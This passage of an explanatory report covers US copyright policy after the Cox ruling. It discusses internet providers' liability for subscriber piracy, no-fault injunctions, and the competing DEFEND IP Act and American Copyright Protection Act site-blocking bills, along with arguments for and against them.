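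Amending the Copyright Act could bring back suits like the one against Verizon. Thomas relied on the absence of secondary liability from the Act's text, and Congress can add it. Congress once took such liability for granted. As Bloomberg Law noted, a congressional report issued shortly before the 1976 Act became law said that the copyright owner's exclusive right to "authorize" uses of a work implied contributory liability. Congress would still have to decide whether an infringement notice is enough to give a provider knowledge, and what the provider must then do. No bill that would restore the older test has come to light.

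A **no-fault injunction** is a court order that requires a company to help stop infringement even though it has done nothing unlawful. The copyright owner gets no damages from it. Perlmutter supported both no-fault injunctions and site blocking and said the "time is right" to act, according to *US copyright chief backs Congress' site-blocking proposal to counter piracy* (Robertson, 2026).

With such an order, the film companies suing RCN could have had The Pirate Bay blocked without first proving that RCN was liable for its subscribers' infringement.

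Providers have reason to prefer site-blocking injunctions to renewed liability. Cox said liability would lead to "mass evictions" from the internet. Blocking a site inconveniences everyone who wants to visit it but doesn't disconnect anyone.

### Whether providers have become more lenient

Perlmutter told the senators that *Cox* had "altered the incentives" for online services to curb infringement, according to Complete Music Update (2026). Sotomayor had given a similar warning in her separate opinion. IPWatchdog's *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony* (2026) replied that the Court neither told providers to ignore infringement nor dismantled their cooperation with copyright owners.

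Both statements can be true. The Court made it much less risky for providers to relax their policies, though it did not tell them to. Measuring how far they have done so would require termination figures from before and after March 2026, and neither argument includes any.

Grande resumed disconnecting infringers only after the labels sued it, which suggests that legal risk matters. One company's behaviour under earlier management is weak evidence about the whole industry, but it fits Perlmutter's concern better than IPWatchdog's reassurance.

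Lawyers interviewed by Bloomberg Law expected less change. Hengl did not regard the ruling as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" for ignoring takedown notices and predicted no material shift in enforcement. Wakolbinger thought that large platforms would continue to act on notices to avoid a reputation as pirate sites. These predictions are more convincing for marketplaces and social networks than for access providers, because a marketplace loses very little by deleting a listing, while a provider loses a household's monthly fee by disconnecting it.

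Providers also have more reason to warn subscribers than to disconnect them. Warnings cost little, and Thomas counted them in Cox's favour. Disconnections cost money and bring less legal protection than before, as they now mainly help a provider defend against vicarious claims and qualify for the safe harbor. The most likely change is therefore that providers keep forwarding notices but disconnect fewer people.

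### The site-blocking bills

Congress last came close to requiring providers to block pirate sites with the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), which it shelved in 2012 after heavy opposition. Representative Zoe Lofgren revived the idea in January 2025 with the Foreign Anti-Digital Piracy Act (FADPA). That July, four senators proposed the Block BEARD Act, which would let a court designate a website as a "foreign digital piracy site" (IPWatchdog, *Bipartisan Bill Would Allow Courts to Compel ISP Blocking*, 2025).

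The sponsors merged the two proposals into the DEFEND IP Act and introduced it on September 24, 2026. Representative Darrell Issa had introduced a rival bill, the American Copyright Protection Act (ACPA), less than two weeks earlier. Neither bill depends on *Cox*, since work on both began before the ruling. But Hughes thought new momentum for such legislation could be a "silver lining" of the decision for copyright owners.

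Both bills would create a two-stage procedure. A copyright owner first asks a federal court to declare that a foreign site is a piracy site. The owner then asks for an order requiring particular companies to block it. Under the DEFEND IP Act, a site qualifies if

- its operators designed it primarily for piracy,
- it has no other commercially significant purpose, or
- somebody intentionally markets it as a place for piracy.

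These criteria resemble the two parts of the *Cox* test, but the court would apply them to the pirate site. The access provider's intent would be irrelevant.

The site's operator would have 20 days to respond, although the court could act without waiting for a response. Before ordering a block, the judge would have to consider whether it was technically feasible and effective, and whether a less burdensome measure was available. An order would last a year, and the copyright owner could renew it. If the site moved to a new address, the owner could ask the court to update the order. Van der Sar sets out these terms in *Unified U.S. Site Blocking Bill Targets ISPs and DNS Resolvers*.

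The bills differ most in whom they cover. Both cover large DNS resolvers, which translate a website's name into the numerical address a computer needs. Only Issa's also covers virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a customer's traffic through other servers and can hide the customer's location. The table also draws on Van der Sar's account of Issa's bill, *U.S. Site Blocking Bill Adds VPNs to the List of Blocking Intermediaries*.

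| | DEFEND IP Act (S. 5529 in the Senate) | ACPA (H.R. 10364) |
|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Senator Thom Tillis, Representative Zoe Lofgren | Representative Darrell Issa |
| Access providers covered | Those with at least 50,000 subscribers | Those with at least 100,000 monthly US users or subscribers |
| DNS resolvers covered | Public resolvers with over $100 million in annual revenue | Those with at least 100,000 monthly US users |
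| VPNs | Exempt if the company provides only VPN or similar services | Covered, with the same 100,000-user threshold |
| Live broadcasts | Owners can seek an order before an event that "will likely violate" their rights | The court can shorten deadlines for "time-sensitive events" |
| Compensation for wrongly blocked sites | None, but the site can ask the court to change the order | Up to $250,000 |

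**The argument for blocking** is that foreign operators are hard to reach. DISH's experience with Virtual Systems supports this, because the streams continued after DISH won in court. The RIAA and the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major film studios, support the DEFEND IP Act. The MPA's chairman, Charles Rivkin, calls blocking a "highly effective tool" against overseas piracy and says it would preserve free speech and the open internet.

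The bill's sponsors say they have learned from the earlier failures. Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren's *Lofgren, Cline, Tillis, Coons, Blackburn, and Schiff Lead Bipartisan Bill* (2026) says previous proposals lacked due process and threatened legitimate websites. Under the new bill, it says, a US court would have to approve every block on clear evidence, and providers could choose the least intrusive method. Providers would be immune from liability if they complied in good faith, and they could ask copyright owners to share the cost.

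**The case against site blocking** is partly that it may cut off lawful websites, since many unrelated sites can share the IP address or cloud host being blocked. EFF made this objection to FADPA and has since opposed both new bills, in *Congress Has Another Site-Blocking Bill, And This One Targets VPNs* (Mullin, 2026) and *Site-Blocking Will Not Defend IP, No Matter the Bill’s Name* (Trendacosta, 2026). Mullin regards site blocking itself as a flawed concept that would undermine basic internet infrastructure.

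A provider can reduce the problem of shared addresses by blocking the site's domain name instead. But the advocacy group Public Knowledge objects that DNS resolvers serve users around the world, so an American order could produce a global block. A resolver could in principle block the site only for American users, but the DEFEND IP Act lets the company choose the method, and the cheapest one may also block users in other countries.

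The judicial safeguards would work best if somebody opposed the application, but pirate operators seldom appear in American courts, as the default judgments against WeLib and Virtual Systems show. An innocent site that shares a server with them may not learn of the case until its visitors disappear. Under the DEFEND IP Act, such a site could ask the court to correct the order but would bear its own losses. It would fare better in that respect under Issa's bill.

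It is uncertain how much piracy the bills would prevent. Blocking a site such as The Pirate Bay makes it harder to find the files that start a BitTorrent download, but it doesn't interrupt swarms that subscribers have already joined, where the monitoring firms gathered their evidence. Blocking is better suited to streaming sites, because the film comes from the site or its host.

A customer could also use a VPN to avoid the block, which the DEFEND IP Act would not prevent. Issa's bill would require VPN companies to take "all commercially reasonable steps" to stop people reaching the site "from the United States", but it does not make clear how. Van der Sar points out that a VPN company could block the site on its American servers, but an American could then connect through Amsterdam. It could instead block the site for everyone who connects from an American address, which would be more effective.

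Neither bill would restore what the labels lost in *Cox*. A provider would have to obey a blocking order, but it would owe no damages for its subscribers' piracy and have no new duty to disconnect them. Hughes described the suit against Cox as an attempt to suppress demand for pirated work, and site blocking as a way to suppress supply.

The Senate version of the DEFEND IP Act went to the Judiciary Committee, and no later action on either bill is known. Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Issa is retiring and Tillis did not seek re-election, so other members would have to reintroduce them.
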